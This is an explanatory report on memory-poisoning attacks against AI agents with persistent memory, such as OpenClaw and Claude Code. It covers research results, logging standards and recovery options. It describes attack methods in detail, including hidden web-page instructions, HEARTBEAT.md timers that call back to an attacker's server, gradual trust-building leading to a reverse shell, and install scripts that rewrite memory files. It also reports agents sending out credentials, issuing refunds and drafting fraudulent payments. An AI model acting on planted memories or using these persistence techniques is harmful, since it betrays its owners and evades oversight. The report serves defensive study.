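# Logging, monitoring and rebuilding AI agents that have persistent memory

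## Agents with persistent memory and what a compromise leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is anything the agent stores in one session and reads in a later one, such as a note on how a user likes her reports, a summary of last week's work, or an instruction file that loads at every start. Persistent memory lets an agent continue unfinished work in a later session. It also lets an attack outlast the session in which it happened, because hostile text saved in the agent's notes may be read again after the attacker has gone.

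Intruders leave things behind on the computers they break into, so security teams keep logs, search them for suspicious activity, and decide after a break-in whether to repair a machine or wipe it and start again. The same practices apply to agents, but an intruder may leave only a single ordinary-looking sentence in an agent's notes file. If that sentence gives a wrong bank account number, for example, no virus scanner will have a signature for it.

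### The loop

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agent: the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model works within a context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. When a session closes, that text is gone unless another component has saved it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents still don't carry over to later sessions by themselves.

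So an agent with memory runs in a cycle, which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, call retrieve, interact and write. Let M_t stand for the contents of memory after session t, with M_0 empty. At the start of session t the user makes a request, x_t, and the memory system searches what the previous session left:

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

Here ρ is whatever search method the system uses, and c_t is the set of memories that the search returns. The system places c_t next to the request, and the model reads both. Then the agent acts. It calls a tool, reads what comes back, calls another, and carries on until it gives a final answer. The request, the actions, the observations and the answer, in order, make up the session's trajectory, τ_t. When the session ends, the memory system writes:

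M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

Yang and colleagues leave the update U unspecified because it differs between systems. One system extracts a few facts from the trajectory, another links new notes to old ones, and a third merges and rewrites. The input to U matters for security because τ_t contains tool results as well as everything the user typed, so a sentence from a stranger's web page goes through the same update as a sentence from the user.

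Real agents save memories at less fixed times than the formula suggests. OpenClaw is an agent runtime that people host themselves on a workstation, in a virtual machine or in a container. An agent on OpenClaw can save a note mid-session, and the software also prompts the agent to save important context just before condensing a long conversation. A scheduled background job later distils the daily notes into a long-term file. The formula still describes the order of events well enough. Something enters a trajectory, an update keeps some version of it, and a later search retrieves that version.

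### An injection that ends and an injection that stays

In indirect prompt injection, an agent follows an instruction hidden in content it reads. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every invoice from then on, even after the email has dropped out of its context.

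The attacker adds a piece of text, p, to one observation in one session and changes nothing else, including the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software and all later tool results. If U drops p, the next session starts from a memory that doesn't contain it. If U keeps p in some form, this is memory poisoning, which means putting false or hostile content into persistent memory to change later behaviour. The attack then works only if a later search returns the poisoned memory and the agent acts on it. Either step can fail, and Yang and colleagues measure the two steps separately.

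An attacker's text may change form when an agent saves it to memory. Yang and colleagues inspect memory after the session in which the text appears and sort what they find into exact copies, paraphrases, fragments that keep part of the meaning, and cases where nothing shows up. They also separate two ways the text can come back. In persistence, a later search returns the entry that the first write created or changed. In propagation, a later write has put the content into a new entry or a previously harmless one. Their setup leaves retrieved memories out of the record that goes to the next write, so old entries aren't copied forward directly. Propagation can still happen because the agent acts on a bad memory and the record of that action then goes into memory.

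Persistent memory spreads an attack out over time. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that summarises and stores something it observed on the web, and the stored summary then steers a tool call days or weeks later in a different task. A detector that examines one turn at a time never examines the observation and the tool call together.

### Where state persists

Persistent memory is only part of an agent's persistent state, which is everything that outlasts a session. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) divides an agent's security boundary into identity (the tokens it works with), execution (the tools it can run) and persistence (the ways it can keep changes across runs). It lists durable changes an attacker might make, including new OAuth consents (standing permissions for one application to act inside another), scheduled runs, altered tasks and permanently approved tools. These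 changes need not appear in M_t.

| Where state persists | What stays there | Can a person read it easily? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, instruction files and identity files | Facts, preferences, rules of conduct, the agent's name and persona | Yes, if they are plain text |
| Summaries | Condensed versions of notes and past sessions | Yes, though the origin of each line is often missing |
| Vector indexes | Lists of numbers that encode passages, for search by meaning | No; a person can only look up the text stored alongside |
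| Skills | Packaged procedures, often with code | Partly; it takes someone who can read code |
| Scheduled tasks | Jobs that start at a set time | Usually through a command that lists them |
| Granted permissions | Approved commands and tools, consents at outside services | Partly; the records sit in several places |
| Tokens | Keys and passwords that other services accept | The string is visible, but it gives no clue to who has a copy |
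| Stores shared with other agents | Common notes, files and databases | Depends on the format, and on knowing which agent wrote what |

Plain text is easy to inspect, but it holds only part of what an agent stores. OpenClaw describes its memory as Markdown files (lightly formatted plain text) with "no hidden state", which is fair as a description of the notes. However, its *Agent workspace* page also lists a separate database for each agent, containing login profiles, transcripts, the search index and standing intents (actions the agent will take when some event occurs). OpenClaw keeps schedules in a database too, so they survive a restart, and a person reads them by requesting a list from the software. Permanent approvals for shell commands are simpler to check because they are in a local text file, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page.

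A person can read an agent's summary and still not know whether it is true or how sure anyone was of it. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent's stored note sometimes dropped the user's hedge, stating the claim more confidently than the user had. Someone who opens the file then sees a plain statement of fact and has no reason to doubt it.

Some memory isn't stored as text. Lin and colleagues describe a system, MemT-1.0, in which each new memory changes the numbers in a matrix, so an auditor can't correct a fact by deleting a line. The auditor would need evidence that connects particular updates to what the system later recalls. Other systems save a model's internal computations on a passage so that it needn't process the passage twice. According to Lin and colleagues, one such system could make different decisions depending on whether it used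 the saved computations or read the same visible text afresh. This was because the saved computations carried information from the context in which the system first made them, which an auditor who read only the text would miss.

Permissions and tokens raise a different problem, because a legible record can be out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check an agent's permissions once at startup and keep relying on the old "allow". It also warns of static keys that several agents share. Anyone with a copy of such a key can keep using it, whatever happens to the agent's notes.

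Shared stores make it harder to tell where one agent ends and another begins. A note that one agent writes can become background knowledge for another, which may serve a different person. Lin and colleagues define memory by content, so they count a shared file, a pending plan or a cached piece of work as memory if it carries the information in question, whatever its designers call it.

### An accounts assistant over twenty days

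Suppose a company runs an accounts assistant that can browse the web, read and write its own notes, and prepare payments in the company's accounts system. For simplicity, it has one session a day, so session numbers match day numbers.

On day 1, an employee asks the assistant to gather details about a supplier. The assistant opens a web page that an attacker has prepared, which gives a false bank account number for that supplier. It saves the number in a note, which becomes part of M_1. The note contains no command and nothing else that looks like an attack.

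On day 8, somebody asks the assistant to tidy up its supplier notes. It merges the note from day 1 with older, correct notes on contacts and payment terms into one supplier summary. The summary lists the false account number alongside true facts, in the company's own format, and doesn't mention the web page. The original note remains, so M_8 contains the number twice.

On day 20 an employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier $40,000. The search c_20 = ρ(M_19, x_20) returns the summary, and the assistant drafts a payment to the attacker's account. The draft is pending in the accounts system until a person approves it.

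The event on day 1 is the entry point, the moment hostile content first entered the agent. The summary and the draft are derived state, meaning any summary, plan, memory or action that an agent produces from an earlier memory. Tracing the draft back to the web page depends on provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of data and of everything made from it. In Yang and colleagues' terms, day 20 is propagation, because the assistant never needs to look at the original note.

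The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. This attacker has to keep working through the agent, unlike the one who prepared the supplier page, who has done nothing since day 1.

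### Cleaning, rollback and rebuild

Cleaning removes or rewrites suspect items and keeps the rest of the agent's state, including its software, skills, schedules, permissions, tokens and every memory that nobody suspected. It discards the least, but it works only if the company finds the right items. If someone deletes only the note from day 1, the false number remains in the supplier summary. Deleting the summary as well would also remove the correct payment terms, so keeping them means rewriting the one bad line by hand. Lin and colleagues note that a single memory can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, vector indexes, general lessons the agent has drawn, shared stores and audit records. A missed trace can lead to recurrence, the return of the bad behaviour after a repair that seemed to work.

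Rollback returns the agent's state to an earlier snapshot, restoring everything in it and discarding everything added later, whether good or bad. Restoring a snapshot from day 5 would remove the supplier summary but bring back the false note. Restoring one from the evening before day 1 would remove both, but would also discard twenty days of legitimate work. The Australian Signals Directorate writes of rolling back to known-good behaviour, but that phrase can mislead. The accounts assistant's behaviour looked good until day 20, although its memory had been bad since day 1.

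How much a rollback restores depends on what went into the snapshot. Microsoft distinguishes a backup of OpenClaw's working files, which leaves out credentials, from a backup of the whole directory, which includes tokens. The full archive that OpenClaw's *Backup* page describes holds configuration, login profiles, credentials and sessions as well. There is also the matter of decisions made since the snapshot. If a user asked the assistant on day 12 to forget a former colleague's phone number, a plain return to day 5 would bring the number back. Lin and colleagues build this into their definition. For a rollback at time t to an earlier point s, they require

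L(rollback(M_t, s)) = P_t(L(M_s))

where L picks out the live memory, the part that the agent can actually use, and P_t applies the deletions and access rules in force today. The agent gets its old memory back, minus whatever it may no longer hold. Audit history stays outside the equation, so the record of what happened between s and t doesn't rewind.

A rebuild, the most thorough response, means discarding the runtime and its state, reinstalling from trusted sources, issuing new credentials and restoring only data that someone has checked. This removes any scheduled job that nobody noticed, and a stolen token stops working once its issuer revokes it. False data can still survive if the checker misses it. For example, if the person who reviews the supplier summary doesn't catch the false account number, the new assistant will have it in memory too.

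The payment draft is in the accounts system, outside the agent, so it stays there whichever of these options the company chooses. Lin and colleagues likewise say that with both rollback and more selective repairs, effects that an agent has already committed to the outside world need separate handling. Somebody has to find the draft and cancel it, or call the bank if a colleague approved it on the afternoon of day 20.

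## How planted instructions survive in OpenClaw and other agents

OpenClaw keeps most of what shapes its agents in files that people can read and edit, so researchers can plant a sentence in one session and see what the agent does with it in the next. The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw as open-source software in late 2025, and it has also been called Moltbot and ClawdBot. Users send it requests through chat services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord.

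### The files that steer an OpenClaw agent

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's files into capability (what the agent can do), identity (how it behaves and whom it trusts) and knowledge (what it has learned). OpenClaw also keeps daily notes and a list of recurring tasks, and other researchers have attacked the task list.

| File or folder | What it holds | What a planted entry could do |
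|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, AGENTS.md | Persona, core values and operating rules | Change the agent's standing rules |
| USER.md | A profile of the owner | Pass off an attacker's address as the owner's |
| MEMORY.md | Facts, preferences and habits | Make an unusual action look routine |
| memory/ | Dated notes on recent work | Carry a false fact into related work |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Tasks to check at regular intervals | Send the agent to an attacker's server on a timer |
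| skills/ | Written procedures and scripts | Run code that the model never reads |

OpenClaw loads its persistent files into the model's context at the start of each session, according to Wang and colleagues. Scripts in the skills folder, however, can run on the computer without passing through the model.

OpenClaw builds its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user request, partly from files in the workspace. An agent that can edit those files can edit its own instructions, and so can anyone who tricks the agent into doing it. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an old rule of computer security that a program shouldn't be able to rewrite the instructions it is running.

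### Microsoft's five-step chain

Microsoft describes how an attacker might get from a single download to lasting control of an OpenClaw agent. It presents this as a plausible scenario, not a real break-in.

1. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and perhaps promotes it in community channels.
2. A developer installs the skill because it looks useful. In a permissive setup the agent may install it without asking anyone.
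3. The skill reaches the agent's state, including tokens, transcripts, settings and the files that hold lasting instructions.
4. The attacker uses the stolen tokens through the same interfaces that the agent uses, so the activity resembles normal automation.
5. The attacker makes the access last by changing the configuration, for example with a new scheduled task or a tool that stays approved.

Deleting the skill after step 5 would leave the scheduled task in place. This is why Microsoft treats a rebuild as a normal part of running OpenClaw.

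An attacker may not need a skill. Microsoft also describes agents that regularly read Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, where one malicious post can reach many of them. The post would work as an indirect prompt injection, steering an agent's tools or changing its memory without adding code to the machine.

### A timer, a trusted stranger and a false habit

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a web page, between markers that imitated the model's own reasoning. When a user asked the agent to summarise the page, the agent ran a shell command that downloaded and executed the researchers' script. OpenClaw didn't ask the user to approve the command and, by default, didn't run it in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer.

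The researchers could already run whatever they liked. To show how an attacker might keep access, they had the script add a few lines to HEARTBEAT.md with instructions to visit a server, look for new tasks and carry them out. By default, OpenClaw has the model work through this file every 30 minutes and includes it in the system prompt of every new chat, so the agent kept returning to the server after the user had moved on from the web page. The researchers later used the server to give the agent a task that sent them the owner's API keys and tokens, which OpenClaw had stored in plain text.

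McCauley and colleagues show that a page like this can work, but they give no success rate. Logs can reveal this kind of attack because the agent contacts an unfamiliar server every half hour, whereas the false bank detail in the accounts assistant's notes produces no such traffic.

Lakera, another AI security company, connected an OpenClaw agent to Discord and talked to it from an account without administrator rights, avoiding any obvious command at first. Over several conversations, MEMORY.md filled with entries that treated this user as trustworthy. The user then offered the agent a program described as a system update. The agent ran it, and in testing the program opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider give commands to the machine.

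Earlier attempts without the gradual preparation had failed, which Lakera takes as evidence that the memories caused the later success. That is reasonable, but Lakera doesn't report how many times it tried either version. Model behavior varies from run to run, so a failed attempt followed by a successful one is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The agent also ran with full administrative privileges, so nothing on the machine would have stopped it once it tried to open the program.

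To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail and to the payment service Stripe (in test mode). They wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent could do harm, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger, refunding every recent charge or deleting its own workspace. They tested each scenario with no poison, then with poison in the agent's knowledge, identity or capability files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation. If it asked a question or stalled, they counted that as a successful defence. They ran 88 test cases on each of four models and averaged the results over five runs.

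| Files poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Averaged over the four models, the success rate rose from 24.6% without poison to between 64% and 74%, depending on which files the researchers had poisoned. In the refund scenario, the agent normally treated a batch of refunds as a serious financial step and asked first. After the researchers had it record a refund habit that the owner didn't have, a request for the usual refunds matched the record, and the agent paid them. In another scenario, the researchers wrote their own web address into USER.md as the owner's backup location, and the agent uploaded credentials there when asked to back up its settings.

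Most of the models rarely refused to save a planted memory. Three of them accepted at least 98% of the attempts to alter MEMORY.md, and Opus 4.6 accepted 75%. When the researchers placed the false memory in the file themselves, the models acted on it in 80% to 100% of runs. Opus 4.6 could refuse harmful instructions in a skill's description because it read them, and it followed them in only 3.3% of runs. When the same sort of harm was in the skill's script, the attack worked every time.

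These figures apply to an attacker who can already send the agent messages. The test software delivered the poison over Telegram as a request to update a file, so the results don't show how often an agent would save the same thing from a web page. Some of the knowledge cases put the false context in the current conversation instead of MEMORY.md.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the agent to be wary of changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the share of legitimate updates that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2% depending on the model, because the agents couldn't tell the two apart.

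### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps notes in files called MEMORY.md. In the version that Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco examined, it placed the first 200 lines of these files in its system prompt. The researchers reached the files through a software package. When a user asks Claude Code to set up a project, it offers to install the packages that the project needs. If the user agrees, the installer automatically runs a script contained in one of them.

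That script overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changed Claude Code's global settings so that a command ran before each of the user's prompts and fed its output to the model. It then edited the user's shell configuration so that the automatic memory feature came back on at every launch, even if the user had disabled it. Ordinary code wrote the files, so the attack didn't depend on the model saving the planted instructions itself.

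The researchers first planted a harmless phrase, and Claude Code then began every answer with it. Next they planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep an API key, the agent recommended a source file the whole team would share, argued against the safer options and gave no warning. The planted instructions lasted across projects, sessions and reboots. Emptying the memory files would have removed only part of the attack, because the changed settings and the edited command line would have stayed.

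A Cisco author names the method MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. The introduction to Help Net Security's interview with Habler, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, presents MemoryTrap as proof that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job). This claims too much, because Cisco demonstrated persistence on one user's machine and reported no test of spread to other users or subagents. In the interview, Habler says that a poisoned memory might spread this way, which is a sensible warning about systems that share context.

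Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so they no longer carry the same authority as the core instructions. According to Cisco, Anthropic also said that it trusts the user of the machine, and therefore any script running as that user, to change settings and memories. It holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is partly reasonable, since a malicious install script could do plenty of damage without touching an agent's memory. But an install script can still write to the memory files.

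### How much the agent's design matters

Agents differ widely in how much planted text they save and how often they act on it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested planted text sent by ordinary email. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any security policy governing what agents remember, since agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction.

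OpenClaw did considerably better in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that saves memories more freely. Both agents used the same model. In the 3,240 test cases, the malicious content was in a web page, an email, a file or another outside source. OpenClaw saved it in 34% of cases, and the saved content affected a later session in 17% of those. The corresponding figures for Hermes were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for attacks on OpenClaw and about 43% for attacks on Hermes.

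The accounts assistant's false bank detail most closely resembles the attacks that planted a made-up fact with no instruction attached. OpenClaw stored 8% of these facts, and 6% of the stored ones changed its later behaviour. Hermes stored 65% and acted on 42% of those. So the day 1 web page would probably have failed against OpenClaw as Dash and colleagues ran it, but would have had a fair chance against Hermes.

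Dash and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how each agent recalls its memories. Hermes puts its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw, they write, consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Wang and colleagues instead report that OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md at every start. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, so an owner would need to know which description fits their installation. Another reason to read the OpenClaw numbers with care is that, for email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues supplied the poison as text labelled as untrusted outside data, and a real attacker wouldn't add that label.

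### Competition from genuine memories, and the passage of time

An attack can look stronger than it is if the agent's memory is otherwise empty. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-examined MINJA, an attack that Shen Dong and colleagues had published the year before. The attacker needs only ordinary user access to a shared agent. They ask questions containing misleading statements, then shorten the questions step by step until the agent has stored a brief, plausible falsehood that can affect later users. Dong and colleagues reported that the falsehood was stored more than 95% of the time and that the attack succeeded about 70% of the time.

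Sunil and colleagues tested the attack in January 2026 on an agent that answers questions about health records. They tried to make it return one patient's data when someone asked about another's. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1. When the researchers gave the agent six legitimate memories, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

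The agent retrieved the three stored questions whose wording was closest to the new one. Genuine questions about the patient were a closer match than the poisoned ones, which also mentioned a second patient number, so the agent tended to retrieve the genuine ones instead. When the researchers let the agent retrieve ten memories and raised the number of poisoned questions from two to four, the attack recovered to 38% and 27%. Sunil and colleagues infer that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison. This may be true of a system that compares spelling, but they tested only one pair of patients. A false note about a supplier's bank account might also be the only note a company has on that account, so there would be no genuine note to retrieve instead.

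Yang and colleagues studied the same question in MemoryDojo with newer models and five memory systems. They usually planted the hostile passage in the first session. They had a second model rewrite the passage over several rounds, keeping the versions that worked best in practice runs. The results below are for agents using GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Poison retrieved, share of later sessions | Runs with a later session affected | The same, with the rewritten passage |
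|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Graphiti nearly always stored the planted instructions but returned them in only a third of later sessions. In one run that the researchers inspected, it had stored them word for word, but the facts it returned to the agent did not include them. An investigator searching the database would have found the instructions even though this retrieval had not delivered them to the model.

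Some runs in MemoryDojo lasted up to 60 sessions, so Yang and colleagues could measure how the danger changes with delay. In four of the systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. In Letta the rate held steady at about 15%, probably because Letta always keeps a core memory in the model's context. The accounts assistant drafts its payment 19 sessions after the entry point, a delay that would not by itself have made it safe in any of the five systems.

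Adding genuine memories weakened the attacks here too. After about 50 harmless sessions, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. But because an agent performs many tasks, 45% of runs in Memora still included at least one later session in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

The agent fairly rarely retrieved a derived entry without the original, as it did on day 20. Such cases of propagation alone made up at most 8% of the poisoned retrievals with the original passage and 17.5% with the rewritten one. The agent retrieved both entries much more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction can look like settled practice when several entries repeat it.

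### Poison that looks harmless when it arrives

An obvious defence is to check each memory before saving it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 hand-checked cases, ten models and three ways of organising memory, and divided the attacks into three levels. At level 1, a single record contains the whole falsehood. At level 2, the attacker spreads it over several records that each look harmless, such as one note that a new server exists, another that it is faster and a third that gives its address. At level 3, the attacker plants an instruction, such as to send a copy of the month-end report to an outside address, that stays dormant until a particular situation arises.

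Without a defence, the attacks changed the agent's answer in 45% of cases at level 1, 52% at level 2 and 77% at level 3. A consistency check run when the agent wrote to memory cut these rates to 4.8%, 22.5% and 27.8%. The check works well when a record is plainly wrong on its own, but less well when the harm appears only after the agent combines several records or reaches the end of the month. A mix of defences, some of which acted when the agent retrieved a memory, cut the overall rate to 10.7%.

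The false account number is only a level 1 attack, but on day 1 a consistency check has nothing to compare it with. The assistant has older notes on the supplier's contacts and payment terms, but none on the supplier's bank account.

Tools that look for prompt injection have a similar weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or other strong signals, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary information. Sunil and colleagues had a model assign a trust score to each memory before storing it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 and gave them all the highest score, although 54 were malicious.

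When Gao and colleagues withheld the poisoned records and asked the same question again, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became clean. The damage was usually reversible in this narrow sense, but they knew exactly which records to withhold because they had planted them.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have attacked OpenClaw users through skills. McCauley and colleagues report that several skills published on ClawHub told OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other private data from Apple computers. Wang and colleagues cite the security firm Koi Security, which counted 341 malicious skills. These cases support the first steps of Microsoft's chain, but they are mostly evidence of conventional malware, which can steal passwords as soon as it runs, without planting a memory for later.

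In February 2026, McCauley and colleagues found more than 17,000 OpenClaw control services open to the internet. About a third ran versions older than the fix for a flaw that let an attacker take over the machine if its user visited a malicious web page.

There is less evidence for memory poisoning itself. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on manipulating AI memory for profit, which the researchers call AI recommendation poisoning. The motive is plausible, because a company gains if an assistant remembers to favour its products. Dash and colleagues list incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but they don't separate attacks by criminals from demonstrations by researchers.

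*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) reviewed more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and 358 GitHub issues with a security label, then selected 162 posts and 180 issues for close study. These document what worried users and which weaknesses developers confirmed, including problems with memory, credentials and plugins. They don't show how often attacks succeed, because people post about what they notice.

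A victim of memory poisoning might notice very little. The owner of a machine infected with Atomic Stealer may find a strange program or an emptied account. The company with the accounts assistant would find a payment to the wrong bank account, which its own software had drafted from its own supplier summary, and could easily mistake it for a typing error. The small number of known cases could therefore mean that attackers have had little interest in the method so far, that companies are failing to recognise it, or both. Malicious skills are the better-documented danger today, but the laboratory results are strong enough that a company shouldn't wait for a widely reported attack before it records what its agents read and save.

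## What to log: the six-agency guidance and the Agent Audit Trail draft

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that companies monitor everything an agent does, including its internal processes. They list user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They also want a log of every change to an agent's identity or privileges, a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, and human-readable records of tool use. They also recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, which is especially useful against poisoned memories.

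A trajectory log is an ordered record of what an agent read, decided and did. An audit log is a record that a company keeps as evidence and the agent can't alter. To protect logs, the agencies recommend running agents in isolated enclaves without write access to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed and approved it.

One of their hypothetical cases shows why deletion needs approval. A company uses an agent to install software patches and gives it wide write access to company computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, even though the insider isn't one of the privileged IT staff.

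A log can mislead even if nobody has altered it. In the agencies' procurement case, the attacker acts through the agent's own identity, so the log entries look legitimate. An entry showing that the agent changed a contract is accurate but doesn't help much unless the log also records what the agent read beforehand.

The guidance doesn't define the fields of a record or explain what counts as a memory interaction, so a company needs to find a format elsewhere.

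### The Agent Audit Trail, field by field

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that stores each event as one record with named fields. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026, and the IETF's status page listed no working group for it. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, is still an individual proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

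The Agent Audit Trail draft also has competitors, including a draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. A related proposal, the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argues that existing logs give no common way to connect what a user wanted, which agents passed the task on, and what the outcome was.

Several of Sharif's fields contain a hash, a short code computed from a longer text. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same hash. Sharif uses the standard function SHA-256, which produces 64 characters. Every record has twelve mandatory fields.

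| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| record_id | A random identifier for the record |
| timestamp | When the event happened |
| agent_id | Which agent acted, preferably under a name that survives restarts |
| agent_version | The version of the agent's software |
| session_id | An identifier that all records of one session share |
| action_type | Tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event |
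| action_detail | Particulars that depend on the type of action |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| trust_level | L0 to L4, for how firmly the agent's identity is established |
| record_phase | Whether the record dates from before, during or after the action |
| parent_record_id | The identifier of the previous record |
| prev_hash | The hash of the previous record |

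Sharif added record_phase in August because a record written after an event can't prove that any check took place beforehand. If a policy denies an action, the denial must now be recorded before the action would have run. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, an action that moves money or changes anything outside the agent needs two records, one of the decision to allow or refuse it and one of the result.

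The field is only a declaration, though, and it can be wrong. In Sharif's example, a payment agent transfers £500 after a sanctions check. The record of the call to the sanctions service is labelled as coming before the action, yet it already contains the call's duration, 145 milliseconds.

There are also fifteen optional fields. Four concern the decision: the model's identifier, a risk score, the reasons for any denial, and any human intervention. Three contain hashes of the input, the output and the full content. Payment agents have fields for cost, sanctions checks and the country whose law applies, and another field records the action's duration. The last four help establish that a record is genuine: a digital signature, a one-time number that exposes replayed records, a timestamp from an outside authority, and the name of the component that wrote the record.

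The name of that component matters if an agent is compromised, because a hijacked agent that keeps its own log can leave events out. Sharif allows an agent to write its own records at the two lowest trust levels, which is looser than the six agencies' advice. From L2 upwards, Sharif recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway that handles all the agent's traffic. In another draft, the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries. The agent doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge them.

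The Agent Audit Trail draft has no action type for memory. A recorder could log a memory write as a tool call if the agent saves notes through a tool, and it could put extra fields in action_detail. But the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and allows only their hashes, so an investigator who had the false account number on day 20 couldn't search the log for it. They could only hash a page they already suspected and look for a match, which would fail if the page had changed at all since day 1.

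### What Azure and AWS record

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud services. *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event that the agent logs automatically, including tool calls, model calls, handoffs between agents, and a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action. The log keeps the arguments and results of tool calls as readable text, unlike Sharif's format.

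It has no separate event for memory either. If an agent saved a note through a tool, the note's text would be in the record of the tool call. But some software, including Hermes and, by one account, OpenClaw, puts memories into the prompt without a tool call. The fields Microsoft documents for model calls include the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the prompt, but not its text. Such a log could show that a prompt had 29,828 tokens without showing that some came from a poisoned note.

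Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends logging a shorter list of fields in *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*: a timestamp, a trace identifier that connects related events, the agent, the session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision and the outcome. A companion document, *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems*, includes memory operations among the things a trace should capture.

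| | Six-agency guidance | Agent Audit Trail | AWS | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Monitor them | Optional hash | Not among the seven fields | Token counts |
| Tool calls | Readable log of use and results | Tool name, with hashes of the data | Type and outcome | Arguments and results |
| Memory | Monitor interactions | No action type | Memory operations in traces | No event type |
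| Reasoning | Monitor it | Optional hash | Reason for each decision | Routing decisions |
| Privilege changes | Log and audit them | Changes of trust level or configuration | Not among the seven fields | Separate log for changes to the agent's identity |
| Exchanges between agents | One log for all | Delegation records | Handoffs in traces | Handoff events |

A company that combined all four would have a good record of tool calls and handoffs, but it would still have to decide for itself what to record about memory.

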